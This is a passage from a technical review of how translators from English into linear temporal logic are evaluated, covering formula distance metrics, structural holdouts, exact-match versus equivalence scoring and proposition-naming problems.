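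The second, the symmetric-difference distance, is the volume of the set of signals that satisfy exactly one of the two formulas, divided by the number of steps.

Madsen and colleagues compare several formulas about a signal between 0 and 1 over 21 steps. The table gives distances from the formula "always between 0.2 and 0.4". The first distance column gives the larger of the paper's two directed distances. The paper's combined table has 0.56 instead of 0.6, apparently by mistake.

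| Compared formula | Pompeiu–Hausdorff | Symmetric difference |
|---|---|---|
| Always between 0.2 and 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.4 at steps 0–10, and between 0.2 and 0.44 at steps 12–20 | 0.6 | 0.036 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.4 at some step | 0.6 | 0.19 |

The second formula leaves only step 11 unconstrained, but a signal can jump to 1 there, 0.6 above the permitted range. The third formula leaves all but one step unconstrained, yet it has the same Pompeiu–Hausdorff distance because that distance depends on the worst step, not the number of wrong steps. The symmetric difference clearly distinguishes the two formulas.

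In one application, these distances gave a better answer than a yes-or-no check. The researchers wanted a genetic circuit that could produce both low and high levels of a protein. The first candidate produced only low levels, and the second could produce both. All of the first circuit's runs met at least one of the two specifications, compared with 83% of the second's, so the yes-or-no check ranked the first circuit higher. The symmetric-difference distance ranked the second higher because it was closer to the desired behaviours, at 0.304 compared with 0.636.

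Both distances depend on choices unrelated to the translator. One is the bounded range in which signals must lie. Widening it from 0–1 to 0–2 in the example would raise the Pompeiu–Hausdorff distances of 0.6 to 1.6. Another is the time horizon. A longer one reduces the symmetric difference but does not affect the Pompeiu–Hausdorff distance. The results also depend on the method of computation. Fewer than 1% of all possible signals stay outside the range 0.2–0.4 at all 21 steps, so "between 0.2 and 0.4 at some step" is very close to "true" under the definition of the distance. But the paper gives a distance of 0.99, because its algorithm replaces "at some step" with a short window in which the signal must stay in range.

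The Pompeiu–Hausdorff distance gives no partial credit for LTL. Propositions are either true or false, so the distance between any two different traces is 1, and the distance between two satisfiable formulas is 0 if they are equivalent and 1 otherwise. The symmetric difference is more useful. *A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic* (Íncer Romeo, Lohstroh and colleagues, 2018) defines a version of it for infinite traces. This distance is the probability that exactly one of the two formulas is true of a random trace, on which each proposition holds at each step with an independent probability of 50%. Testing both formulas on random traces generated this way would estimate that probability.

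In the running example, the distance depends on the first step at which A or B holds. Three cases are equally likely at that step: A alone, B alone, or both. The robot will almost certainly visit both places eventually, so the reference formula is true in the two cases where B holds.

| Formula | Cases in which it disagrees with the reference | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 and 2 | None | 0 |
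| Output 3 | A alone | 1/3 |
| Output 4 | A alone, B alone | 2/3 |
| Output 5 | Both together | 1/3 |
| "True" | A alone | 1/3 |
| "False" | B alone, both together | 2/3 |

Unlike token overlap, the distance correctly ranks output 4 as the worst of the five. But the formula "true" scores as well as outputs 3 and 5, and "false" scores as well as output 4. Output 3 cannot score better than "true" because almost every random infinite trace satisfies output 3.

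Two formulas can have a distance of zero without being equivalent. F A and F B are both true with probability 1, so a translator that returns F B for "Go to A" gets full credit. G A and G B also have a distance of zero, because both are true with probability 0. Limiting the traces to a fixed number of steps makes the distance positive, but its size depends on the limit. For F A and F B, it is 50% on one-step traces and about 3% on six-step traces, and it approaches zero as the traces get longer.

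The distance can also be hard to compute, because it requires counting all the ways to satisfy a formula. Íncer Romeo and colleagues reduce the work by measuring parts of a formula separately when those parts do not refer to the same propositions at the same steps.

An evaluator can make the distance more realistic by giving some traces more weight than others, which Íncer Romeo and colleagues leave for later work. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026), a newer proposal for continuous signals, compares formulas only on a chosen set of admissible trajectories, up to a fixed time horizon. Such choices can change the score considerably. For example, if the weights exclude traces that first visit A and B at the same time and leave the others equally likely, output 5 is at distance 0 from the reference, "true" is at 1/2, and output 4 is at 1.

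## When a test formula counts as new

To test how a translator handles new formula structures, researchers need a structural holdout, a test set whose formula skeletons do not occur in the training data. To build one, they must decide when two skeletons are the same. If their comparison misses a match, a familiar structure stays in the test set, and they may credit the translator with generalising when it has only repeated what it learned.

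### Leakage through equivalent formulas

The simplest way to decide whether a test formula is new is to compare its string with those in the training data. Suppose the training data contains G ¬a and the test set contains ¬F a. The strings differ, so this comparison counts ¬F a as new, although both formulas mean that a never happens. A translator can learn G ¬a from the training sentences and return it for the test sentence. An equivalence check accepts this output as a success on a new structure, so the leak from the training data inflates the score. Exact match rejects the same output, despite its correct meaning, because the test set records ¬F a.

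Some datasets contain many such pairs. Bayat and colleagues generated 897 base formulas, then rewrote each one so that negations apply only to propositions, which turns ¬F a into G ¬a. They kept each rewritten formula whose string differed from the original, which added 578 formulas and brought the total to 1,475. They tested prompted models, so they did not need a training set. If someone else trained a model on these formulas and held out a random fifth for testing, about 185 of the 295 test formulas would have an equivalent partner in the training data.

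Pairs also occur by accident. Bayat and colleagues count 42 unique formulas among the 43 templates of VLTL-Bench, and 61 among the 65 formulas of another robot dataset. Splitting either dataset by template could put one version of a formula in the training set and another in the test set.

### Comparing skeletons under every renaming

An equivalence check alone does not solve the problem, because it treats different letters as different propositions. Spot would report that F a and F b are not equivalent, although they have the same skeleton. The comparison has to allow for renaming. Two formulas φ and ψ count as the same structure if some one-to-one renaming π of the propositions in ψ gives

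φ ≡ π(ψ),

where ≡ means logical equivalence.

Renaming propositions by order of appearance, so that the first one in each formula becomes a, the second becomes b, and so on, can make the program treat one structure as two. This happens when equivalent formulas list their parts in different orders. For example, F a ∧ G b and G b ∧ F a are equivalent. The first keeps its letters, but in the second, b appears first and becomes a, which gives G a ∧ F b. The renamed formulas are not equivalent, because a trace where a holds at every step and b holds only at the second step satisfies G a ∧ F b but violates F a ∧ G b.

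Sorting the conjuncts by operator before naming the propositions fixes this example but not every case. In F a ∧ F b ∧ (¬a U b), the first two conjuncts are identical until their propositions are named. Depending on which comes first, the result is F a ∧ F b ∧ (¬a U b) or F a ∧ F b ∧ (¬b U a), and these are not equivalent either.

Bayat and colleagues rename propositions by first occurrence before they filter out duplicates. F a ∧ G b and G a ∧ F b have the same structure but could both pass this filter, so 897 is an upper bound on the number of different structures among their base formulas. The count can't be too low, because two formulas that are equivalent after any renaming have the same structure.

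The reliable method is to try every renaming. Five propositions have 5! = 120 renamings, so comparing two formulas takes at most 120 equivalence checks. Comparing every pair in a set of 47 skeletons takes at most 129,720 checks, or less than four hours at a tenth of a second each. The method becomes impractical for the longest formulas in Bayat and colleagues' benchmark, which have ten propositions and so more than 3.6 million renamings. A program can first rule out many pairs by comparing properties that renaming cannot change, such as the number of traces that repeat a single step forever and satisfy the formula.

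Equivalent formulas can also mention different numbers of propositions. For example, F a ∨ F(a ∧ b) is equivalent to F a, so b has no effect. A program can detect this by replacing b with an unused letter and checking whether the meaning changes. If the meaning stays the same, the program can replace b with "true" before comparing the skeletons.

Once the program has grouped the formulas by structure, the researcher assigns whole groups to training or testing. If the researcher later generates more training formulas, the program must compare their structure with the test set too.

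### Five kinds of generalisation in Lang2LTL

*Lang2LTL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the system that translated the running example, was also an early test of structural generalisation. The paper distinguishes five ways a test command can differ from the training data. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Kind of generalisation | In the training data | In the test set |
|---|---|---|
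| Paraphrase | "Go to the bank" | "Visit the bank" |
| Substitution | F bank ∧ F shop, and F bank | F shop |
| Vocabulary shift | F bank, and nothing about a shop | F shop |
| Unseen instance of a known template | F A ∧ F B | F A ∧ F B ∧ F C |
| Unseen formula | No formulas from the "Visit" template | F A ∧ F B |

Only the last two require a new skeleton. Lifting handles most of the second and third, because the translation model sees placeholders instead of names. For the last two, Liu and colleagues used Spot to exclude from the training data any skeleton equivalent to one in the test set.

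Their dataset has 49,655 pairs of sentences and lifted formulas, with 2,125 different formulas but only 47 skeletons. The researchers collected 1,156 commands, then generated more pairs by permuting the placeholders in each sentence and its formula.

Both totals follow from the catalogue of 15 formula types. Six types, such as visiting or avoiding a set of places, take one to five propositions, which gives 30 skeletons. Six more always take two propositions and give one skeleton each. The other three limit the number of visits to one place, from one visit to five, which gives another 15. That makes 51 skeletons, but "visit A", the three kinds of ordered visit with a single place, and "visit A at least once" all reduce to F A. (The catalogue prints ¬F a for the last of these, presumably by mistake.) Removing the four repeats leaves 47. Filling these skeletons with every ordered choice from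 five letters gives 2,125 formulas.

The larger total therefore counts F A ∧ F B and F B ∧ F A as different formulas. Order doesn't affect meaning in three of the types, and removing their reordered copies leaves 1,243 different meanings. A random split of the 2,125 strings would often put formulas with the same meaning in both the training and test sets. For example, the command to visit all five places has 120 equivalent strings.

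### Formula and type holdouts

Liu and colleagues avoided such a split by testing their translation models in three ways:

- In the utterance holdout, the test sentences are new but their formulas are not.
- In the formula holdout, the test formulas have a known type but a new number of propositions, so the model may have learned to translate visits to two and four places and then face a visit to three.
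- In the type holdout, the training data contains no formulas of the tested types.

For the formula and type holdouts, they used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the formulas or types into five groups, holding out each group in turn, and averaging the results. Each type-holdout test therefore covers only about three of the 15 types, even if it contains thousands of sentences. Similarly, English and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of templates in VLTL-Bench limits its logical variety.

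Accuracy fell on both structural holdouts. Liu and colleagues show most of these results in charts, but the text of the paper's first version gives the extremes. On the utterance holdout, the best model was a fine-tuned GPT-3, which scored 93.86%. On the type holdout, GPT-3 prompted with examples did best, but it averaged only 15.8% and varied widely across the five groups. The fine-tuned model was also the best on the formula holdout. In the final version, prompted GPT-4 did better than prompted GPT-3, and only these prompted models achieved meaningful accuracy on the type holdout. All of these models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

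The successes on new types were mostly for short formulas or formulas that shared parts with types in the training data. So even with a perfect split, some new structures are much closer to the training data than others. The catalogue includes G(a ↔ X b) and G(a → X b), which differ by one symbol. It also includes a W b and ¬a W b, which become the same if renaming may replace a proposition with its negation. All four are different skeletons by the usual definition, so a split can hold out one member of a pair and train on the other, which is a fairly mild test.

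### Constrained decoding and unknown formula types

Part of the fall came from outputs that were not valid formulas. The final version adds type-constrained decoding to a fine-tuned T5 model. Like GraFT, this limits the model to grammatical tokens. Once the formula's syntax tree reaches a set height, the decoder allows only propositions, which forces the formula to end. This barely changed accuracy on the utterance holdout but raised it considerably on the other two holdouts. Liu and colleagues conclude that the unconstrained model was more likely to make syntax errors on unfamiliar formulas. Such errors fail both exact match and an equivalence check, so changing the scoring method could not have removed this part of the fall.

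Liu and colleagues also sorted the errors of three fine-tuned models into five classes:

1. syntax errors
2. formulas of a known but incorrect type
3. formulas of the right type with the wrong number of propositions
4. formulas of the right type with the propositions in the wrong places
5. valid formulas of no known type

The last class was the most common for all three models. They often wrote formulas from outside the catalogue even though this analysis covers only the utterance holdout, where every correct formula had occurred in training.

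These outputs were all wrong if the researchers scored them with Spot's equivalence check. If they compared tokens instead, the class would also include correct formulas such as outputs 1 and 2 of the running example, which do not match the catalogue's formula for an ordered visit.

The evidence does not settle which test the paper used. The paper describes exact token match as the fine-tuning target but does not state how it scored the holdouts, and it mentions Spot only for comparing skeletons. The README of the Lang2LTL code repository lists Spot as required software, but the skeleton comparison could explain that. It describes the evaluation script only as containing functions to evaluate translation and planning. The paper's first version writes "go to D, but only after visiting C" as (¬D U C) ∧ F D, with the two parts in the opposite order from the catalogue.

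On the utterance holdout, the uncertainty affects at most about 6% of the fine-tuned GPT-3's outputs, because the rest already count as correct. The uncertainty is much greater on the type holdout, because nearly all outputs failed and the models had never seen how the dataset writes the correct formulas.

### A structural holdout from 2026

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as correct if Spot verifies that it is equivalent to the reference formula. Its test of unseen patterns uses sentences from Bayat and colleagues' work, divided so that no test formula has the same operator structure as a training formula once the propositions are abstracted. The test set has 249 formulas, each with eight wordings.

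Their translator is a small classifier that builds the formula's syntax tree from the top down, choosing an operator or a proposition for each open position. They first trained it on 4,680 of the original sentences, then added 16,000 sentences from a grammar fitted to the training formulas and 7,488 paraphrases of such sentences.

| System | Training data | Equivalent to reference |
|---|---|---|
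| Tree-building classifier | Original sentences only | 44.1% |
| Tree-building classifier | Original and generated sentences | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best fine-tuned language model | Original and generated sentences | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Prompt only | 74.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Prompt only | 73.3% |

The generated sentences introduced structures that the original training data lacked. Schön and colleagues report that none of the generated formulas has the same structure as a test formula or is equivalent to one. The improvement of 22 percentage points is therefore good evidence that training on more varied structures also helps a model translate other structures. In one of the three training runs on the original sentences alone, 96% of the errors had the wrong operator structure. Unlike the formulas of unknown type in Lang2LTL, these cannot be correct translations written differently,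 because they had already failed Spot's check for equivalence to the reference.

The overlap test still has two gaps. First, for the original training sentences, Schön and colleagues report only that the operator structures differ from those in the test set. G ¬red and ¬F red would pass that test even though they are logically equivalent, and it is unclear how many such pairs the data contains. Second, the dataset Schön and colleagues describe may differ from Bayat and colleagues' main benchmark. The former is described as having five colours and eleven operators, and the latter as having ten placeholders and nine operators.

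The other gap is that the paper does not say whether the equivalence check on the generated formulas allowed for renaming. If it did not, G ¬red in training and ¬F blue in the test set would pass both checks, because their operator structures differ and they are not equivalent as written. But replacing red with blue makes them equivalent. Either gap could make the translator look better on new structures than it is.

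A low score on a structural holdout may reflect the difficulty of the test formulas as well as their novelty. Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy falls as formulas become larger and more deeply nested. To isolate the effect of novelty, a researcher would need a second test set of formulas with familiar structures and similar size and depth. The two prompted models give a rough idea of the difficulty, since they were not fine-tuned on this split and missed about a quarter of the test pairs.

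For such general-purpose models, researchers can guarantee only that a structure is absent from the prompt. A common formula such as G(a → F b) is probably somewhere in their training data. Randomly generated formulas, like those of Bayat and colleagues, are less likely to be there, but they don't resemble the requirements people write as closely.

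## How the metric changes the measured drop on new structures

Even on a clean structural holdout, an exact-match score can fall for two reasons. The translator may get more formulas wrong, or it may get just as many right but write fewer of them the way the dataset does. Only the first is a failure to generalise. Readers can't tell which happened from the exact-match score alone, so a reported drop on new structures may come from more wrong formulas, more correct formulas written differently from the dataset's, or both.

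### Two factors in one score

An exact match always has the right meaning, so exact-match accuracy E is a product:

E = S × m.

S is semantic accuracy, the share of outputs with the correct meaning, which in translation means outputs logically equivalent to their reference formulas. The other factor, m, is the share of those correct outputs that are also exact matches. The invented numbers below show three ways E could fall from 91% to 30%.

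| Case | Semantic accuracy | Match rate | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | 95% | 96% | 91% |
| New structures, more wrong formulas | 31% | 96% | 30% |
| New structures, different spelling | 95% | 32% | 30% |
| New structures, both | 55% | 54% | 30% |

The ratio of new to old E equals the ratio of new to old S times the ratio of new to old m. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so an evaluator who knows both factors can calculate how much of the proportional fall in E comes from each.

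The exact-match rate may fall on new structures because the model has never seen the dataset's way of writing them. Suppose the training data covers "Go to A, but only after visiting B", and a test sentence adds that the robot may visit B only after C. The reference might be F A ∧ (¬A U B) ∧ (¬B U C). The three conjuncts can be ordered and grouped into twelve different syntax trees. A translator that always got the meaning right but chose among these trees at random would match the reference about 8% of the time.

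Longer formulas make this worse. If a formula involves k independent choices of spelling, and the model has probability r of making each one as the dataset does, the match rate is rᵏ. With r at 80%, the match rate is 51% for three choices and 26% for six.

But the match rate may also stay high if one template library produced all the references. A model can learn the library's conventions from the training structures, such as listing conjuncts in the order of the sentence, and apply them to new structures. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) shows how uniform such data can be. Its system, Req2LTL, scored 95.3%, 94.5% and 96.7% on three academic benchmarks with short, regular formulas, although the test accepted only identical strings. Since m can't be lower than E, the match rate was at least 94.5% on each. Two systems that prompt general-purpose models, NL2LTL and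 nl2spec, scored around 90%.

### Satisfying traces from a small Transformer

The fullest set of paired scores comes from an older experiment on a different task, which involved no English sentences. In *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks*, Hahn, Kreber and colleagues (2020) trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to read an LTL formula and write a trace that satisfies it. Spot supplied one satisfying trace for each training formula, although most formulas have many.

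For example, (b U a) ∧ (a U ¬a) requires b to hold until a holds, and a to hold until a is false. Spot's trace starts with b alone, followed by a, while the model's starts with a, followed by a step without a. Both satisfy the formula, but the model's trace is not an exact match because it differs from Spot's. For this task, E is the share of identical traces, which the paper calls syntactic accuracy, and S is the share of satisfying traces, which it calls semantic accuracy.

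The researchers used pattern formulas, which join up to eight common specification patterns with "and", and random formulas, which come from Spot's generator. The sizes in the table are the number of nodes in each formula's syntax tree.

| Training formulas | Test formulas | Syntactic accuracy | Semantic accuracy | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Patterns | 69.1% | 96.8% | 71% |
| Random, up to size 35 | Random, up to size 35 | 83.8% | 98.5% | 85% |
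| Random, up to size 35 | Random, larger, up to size 50 | 67.6% | 92.2% | 73% |
| Random, up to size 126 | Patterns | 1.0% | 24.7% | 4% |
| Patterns | Random, up to size 126 | 0.5% | 38.5% | 1% |

(The paper prints the 0.5% as a second "semantic accuracy", evidently by mistake.)

On longer random formulas, syntactic accuracy fell by 16.2 percentage points, but semantic accuracy fell by only 6.3. The lower match rate accounts for about 69% of the proportional fall in syntactic accuracy. The drop measured by exact match is therefore more than twice the modest drop in semantic accuracy.

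The choice of metric changes the conclusion more in the last two rows. Syntactic accuracies of 1.0% and 0.5% suggest that almost nothing carried over from one kind of formula to the other. The semantic scores show partial transfer, since the models solved about a quarter of the formulas in one direction and well over a third in the other. But much of the drop was real, since on the pattern test set the model trained on random formulas scored 72 points lower in semantic accuracy than the one trained on patterns. If its match rate had stayed at 71%, its syntactic accuracy would still have been only about 18%.

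The difference between the two scores, S − E, can hide this change in the match rate. Hahn and colleagues write that the gap increases dramatically when a model moves to the other kind of formula. The gap was 27.7 percentage points for the model trained and tested on patterns, 38.0 for training on patterns and testing on random formulas, and only 23.7 for training on random formulas and testing on patterns. The gap equals S(1 − m), so it can shrink when the model gets fewer formulas right, even if the match rate m falls sharply.

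In the move from random formulas to patterns, the randomly trained model had more trouble with combinations of patterns than with the unfamiliar patterns themselves. It solved 81.8% of the 55 patterns when given them one at a time, with a match rate of 60%. On the test set, which joined these same patterns together, it solved 24.7%, with a match rate of 4%.

On a separate collection of 11 patterns, the model trained on patterns produced no exact matches but solved four, so its exact-match score was the same as if it had solved none. Exact match couldn't be used on another 5,704 formulas because Spot had failed to find a trace for any of them within 60 seconds. The model solved 83% of these, which the researchers could verify because checking a trace is much easier than finding one.

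Semantic accuracy can also overstate what a model has learned on this task. A trace on which no proposition ever holds satisfies many common patterns, including F p → (q U p), which is true if p never holds. A model that always returned this trace would get some formulas right even though its output didn't depend on them. Some of the apparent transfer could come from such easy answers.

The same team found a similar gap when the outputs were circuits. In *Neural Circuit Synthesis from Specification Patterns*, Schmitt, Hahn and colleagues (2021) trained Transformers to design a circuit that satisfies an LTL specification or, if no circuit can, to produce a strategy that makes every circuit violate it. The scores below are for a single answer per specification.

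| Specifications | Syntactic accuracy | Semantic accuracy | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some circuit satisfies them | 39.0% | 50.8% | 77% |
| No circuit satisfies them | 23.0% | 55.4% | 42% |

The model got more of the second group right, but exact match makes that group look much harder. For smart-home specifications, which lay outside the training distribution, Schmitt and colleagues report only semantic accuracy (19.0% for a single answer), so the exact-match rate is unknown.

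### Less freedom in translation

These experiments probably exaggerate how far the match rate falls in translation. Two correct traces for the same formula can describe entirely different behaviour, whereas two correct translations of a sentence differ only in how they express the same meaning. The sentence also suggests how to write the formula, through the order of its clauses and through words such as "until" and "always" that point to particular operators.

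The English sentence does not always determine which of two equivalent formulas is the reference, though. The benchmark of Bayat and colleagues contains formulas such as ¬F a alongside rewritten versions such as G ¬a, and language models paraphrased the sentences for both. "prop_1 must never occur" is a good paraphrase for either formula, but the examples in the researchers' prompt translate it as G(!prop_1). A model that followed the example would match the rewritten reference but not the original.

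Match rates for translation can be low even without new structures. In the ATL\* experiments of Aruta and colleagues, the language-model judge marked 69.4% of GPT-5.4's translations of the 218 test sentences as correct when the prompt had no examples, but only 21.3% matched exactly, a match rate of 31%. The match rate was 54% for GPT-4.1 with examples and 71% to 77% for the strongest fine-tuned models, which were trained on 765 sentences written by the same two people as the test set. Familiarity with the dataset's style therefore seems to raise the match rate considerably.

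Some mismatches came from renamed propositions rather than from structure. The judge accepted "patient_discharged" for "discharged", for example. With a fixed list of propositions, the match rate might therefore have been higher than 31%. Danso and colleagues supplied such a list, and their averages imply a match rate of at most about 77%, if both figures have the same denominator.

These match rates help bound older results. Suppose Lang2LTL's 15.8% on new formula types was an exact-match score. Even if only 31% of its correct translations matched the reference exactly, its semantic accuracy would have been about 51%, still far below its 93.86% exact-match score on familiar formulas. The metric could explain the whole drop only if the match rate were about 17% or less. This check is rough because the two Lang2LTL scores come from differently prepared models.

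*Formal Specifications from Natural Language* (2022) reports another large drop. A language model trained on sentences paired with common LTL patterns scored 100% on that kind of data, while a model trained on circuit-synthesis specifications scored 37.11% on it. The paper found no generalisation in the other direction. It gives a single accuracy for each test, and if the 37.11% counts exact matches, it is a lower bound on semantic accuracy.

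### Equivalence scores for complex formulas

Bayat and colleagues show that translators get harder formulas wrong more often, even when any formula equivalent to the reference counts as correct. For each of five language models, prompted without examples, they used logistic regression to estimate how each of five complexity measures changes the odds of success when the others stay fixed. They then combined the results for the five models.

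The last column of the table illustrates the size of each association when one measure rises by one standard deviation, for a sentence that a model initially has a 70% chance of translating correctly.

| Measure | Combined coefficient | Models with a significant result | A 70% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the smallest Büchi automaton found | −0.815 | 4 of 5 | 51% |
| Smallest syntax tree among equivalent formulas in the benchmark | −0.438 | 5 of 5 | 60% |
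| Temporal depth | −0.257 | 5 of 5 | 64% |
| Length of the sentence | −0.090 | 1 of 5 | 68% |
| Size of the reference formula's own syntax tree | −0.088 | 0 of 5 | 68% |

Temporal depth is the largest number of temporal operators nested inside one another. The second and last rows separate the complexity of a formula's meaning from the length of the formula as written. Equivalent formulas have the same smallest tree in the benchmark, even if one is much longer. Complexity of meaning consistently predicted failure, while the extra length made little difference.

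An exact-match score on the same outputs would probably fall faster than a logical-equivalence score as formulas grew, because larger formulas can be written in more ways. A structural holdout with larger formulas than the training data would therefore tend to lower both factors.

Poor test sentences can also lower an equivalence score. Bayat and colleagues reviewed paraphrases that every model had failed on and rewrote those that needed it, which made up 29.3% of all paraphrases. This raised average success by 9.28 percentage points without examples in the prompt and by 10.65 points with them. Complex formulas are harder to paraphrase, so some of the original failures on them came from the sentences rather than the translators.

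The benchmark has no training set, so it does not isolate the effect of new structures. Bayat and colleagues also tested the same models on the templates of VLTL-Bench, where success rates without examples ranged from 61.9% to 73.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same on both, with 69.05% on VLTL-Bench and 67.69% on the new benchmark, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 66.67% to 44.54%. Small differences in the VLTL-Bench scores mean little, because the percentages all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 42, and one answer changes a score by 2.4 points.

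### The dispute over COGS

Researchers in semantic parsing, the wider task of turning sentences into logical forms, have had much the same argument about a benchmark called COGS. In its training data, phrases such as "on the table" modify only objects, as in "Emma ate the cake on the table". In one of its test sets, they modify subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". COGS counts an output as correct only if it matches the reference string exactly. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) lists nine published results on this test set, all 0%.

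They trace much of the failure to details that carry no meaning. COGS names each variable after a word's position in the sentence, so a cake is x_1 in one sentence and x_3 in another. Any consistent renaming would leave the meaning unchanged, but exact match requires the same numbers as the reference. In the training data, modifying phrases appear only in later positions, so the models get no training in writing the low numbers that a modified subject needs.

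Wu and colleagues tested this explanation on networks trained from scratch, which initially scored 0% on modified subjects. They moved the object to the front in 5% of the training sentences that contained a prepositional phrase, so that modified nouns appeared early without being subjects. A Transformer's score then rose to 18.6%, and the score of an LSTM, an older type of network, rose to 8.1%.

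A further change raised the scores to 82.7% and 88.7% but made the test weaker. The researchers added training sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", in which a verb phrase modifies the subject, and in the easier version they labelled this relation with the same symbol as in the test set. The models were therefore trained on something very close to the structure that the test was supposed to hold out.

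The revised benchmark, ReCOGS, also replaces the score with Semantic Exact Match, which accepts any order of conjuncts and any one-to-one renaming of variables. For the simple logic that COGS uses, this amounts to an equivalence check. On modified subjects, the LSTM averaged 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%, so the earlier scores of zero had exaggerated the failure. Most of the drop remained, however, since both models scored close to 100% on familiar structures.

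Wu and colleagues changed the score, the logical forms and the training data together, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the score. Their error analysis suggests that rescoring the original outputs would have raised accuracy only a little. The reference puts the term for the modifying phrase right after the opening nouns, and none of the original models' outputs did so. Under a score that ignores order, this would not count as an error. But the models also attached the phrase only to positions they had seen in training, which often gives the sentence the wrong meaning.

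The way references are written can lower semantic accuracy itself by making the task harder to learn. This may be why the T5 model in NL2TL did much better with infix formulas than with prefix ones. The formula E = S × m separates S from m for a given set of outputs, but it cannot show what the same model would have learned from another notation.

For LTL, the revised score could safely ignore the order of conjuncts, but not the names of propositions. A bound variable in COGS is an arbitrary label, whereas A and B in a lifted formula stand for particular phrases in the sentence. Swapping them in F A ∧ (¬A U B) gives F B ∧ (¬B U A), which sends the robot to the two places in the wrong order.

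### The missing experiment

No published study of translation into LTL appears to report both exact match and equivalence for the same outputs on a structural holdout. Schön and colleagues use a structural holdout but report only equivalence. Quansah and Bonnah also report only equivalence, as do Andresel and colleagues, and neither study has a structural holdout.

Anyone with a fine-tuned translator could run the missing comparison:

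1. Build a structural holdout, comparing skeletons for equivalence under every renaming.
2. Build a second test set with familiar structures but new sentences, matched to the first in formula size and temporal depth.
3. Save every output and score it by token match, by match after sorting and other rewriting, and by equivalence.
4. Report E, S and m for both test sets, along with the numbers of invalid outputs and timeouts.

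The fall in exact match is due to the translator if m is about the same on both sets, and to the score if S is about the same and m falls. Measuring exact match after rewriting the formulas would also show how much of a fall in m comes from simple differences such as the order of conjuncts.

The match rate is measured only on correct outputs, so the test needs enough of them. With 1,000 test sentences and a semantic accuracy of 16%, 160 outputs are correct. If half of those are exact matches, the 95% margin of error on the match rate is about 8 percentage points, and it is larger if many sentences share a formula.

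A second training run could show whether the model had learned the dataset's conventions for writing formulas. The researchers would replace each training reference with a randomly chosen equivalent formula but keep the sentences and test references unchanged. The match rate on familiar structures should then fall, because the training data would no longer favour one way of writing them. Semantic accuracy could also change, since inconsistent references may be harder to learn from, so the researchers would need to measure both again.

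The training objective may also affect the measured drop. In their final training stage, Quansah and Bonnah reward a formula for being readable, satisfiable and non-trivial, and subtract points if it needs repair, but they don't reward it for matching the reference. A model trained this way could drift from the dataset's way of writing formulas even on familiar structures, which would lower its exact-match score on both test sets and make the drop between them look smaller.

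## When the reference formula or its vocabulary is in doubt

An equivalence check shows whether an output agrees with the dataset's reference formula, which isn't always the same as capturing what the sentence's writer meant. The output may use different propositions from the reference or follow another legitimate reading of the sentence. The reference may be wrong, or the two formulas may differ only in situations that can never occur. An evaluator can handle each problem, but the remedies differ.

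### Different propositions

Suppose the reference is `F discharged` and a translator returns `F patient_discharged`. Spot treats the two names as unrelated propositions, so it reports that the formulas are not equivalent. Danso and colleagues consider an equivalence check meaningless in such cases.

The usual remedy is a fixed mapping, a list of propositions and their meanings that the translator must use. Quansah and Bonnah supply one with each requirement. Saha and colleagues also check every output against the list and ask the model to repair any formula that uses a name not on it. Two of the systems they compared with their own had to take the names from the sentence and sometimes chose the wrong ones, which alone made the whole formula count as wrong.

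A fixed mapping has two drawbacks. Some fine-tuned translators accept only a sentence, so they can't take the mapping as input. The mapping can also lack propositions that the sentence needs. For Virginia's driving code, Saha and colleagues had a language model generate a library of 352 propositions. One section of the code describes several forms of aggressive driving, including speeding and following too closely, but the system translated it as G ¬ego_aggressive_driving. This formula uses only permitted names, but it is of little use for testing a self-driving car on each form separately.

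Supplying the propositions also changes what the score measures. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) treats translation into first-order logic as two steps, choosing a vocabulary and then writing a formula in it. If the vocabulary is fixed, the score covers only the second step. English and colleagues likewise score translation separately from the matching of propositions to conditions in the world.

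If the translator has already chosen its own proposition names, the evaluator can align them with the reference before checking equivalence. The evaluator uses the names, their descriptions and the sentence being translated to pair each proposition in the output with one in the reference that has the same meaning. The evaluator should choose the pairs without looking at how they affect the score.

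A program that tries every renaming and keeps the most favourable one can hide serious errors. For "Go to A, but only after visiting B", the output F B ∧ (¬B U A) sends the robot to the two places in the wrong order. Swapping the letters turns it into the reference formula, so the program would count it as correct. It would also accept F shop as a translation of "Go to the bank". Trying every renaming suits comparisons of formula skeletons, where the letters have no meaning, but the letters in a translation stand for particular places.

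Alignment also fails if the translator uses one proposition where the reference uses two. Danso and colleagues considered automatic renaming for fine-tuned translators, but a manual check showed them that the propositions these systems chose often didn't reflect the sentence's logical structure. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), an audit of two first-order datasets, found an extreme case in a reference formula that used the single predicate WorksInNewsIndustryAndReportsOnEvents. No one-to-one renaming can match that predicate to a translation with separate predicates for the two conditions.

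### Language models as judges

Some evaluators use a language model to judge whether an output is faithful, because the model can allow for differences in naming. Aruta and colleagues do this for ATL\*, a logic for describing what groups of agents can achieve. If an output is not an exact match, a language model compares it with the reference and the original sentence.

They give three reasons for not checking formal equivalence instead. The names of agents and propositions come from the individual sentence, so there is no shared model of a system in which to evaluate both formulas. A faithful output may use different names from the reference. And checking equivalence in ATL\* takes a lot of computation.

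A shared vocabulary would answer the first two. Two formulas are equivalent if they agree in every model or, for LTL, on every trace, so equivalence does not require a particular model. The formulas only need to use the same names, which a fixed mapping or an alignment can ensure.

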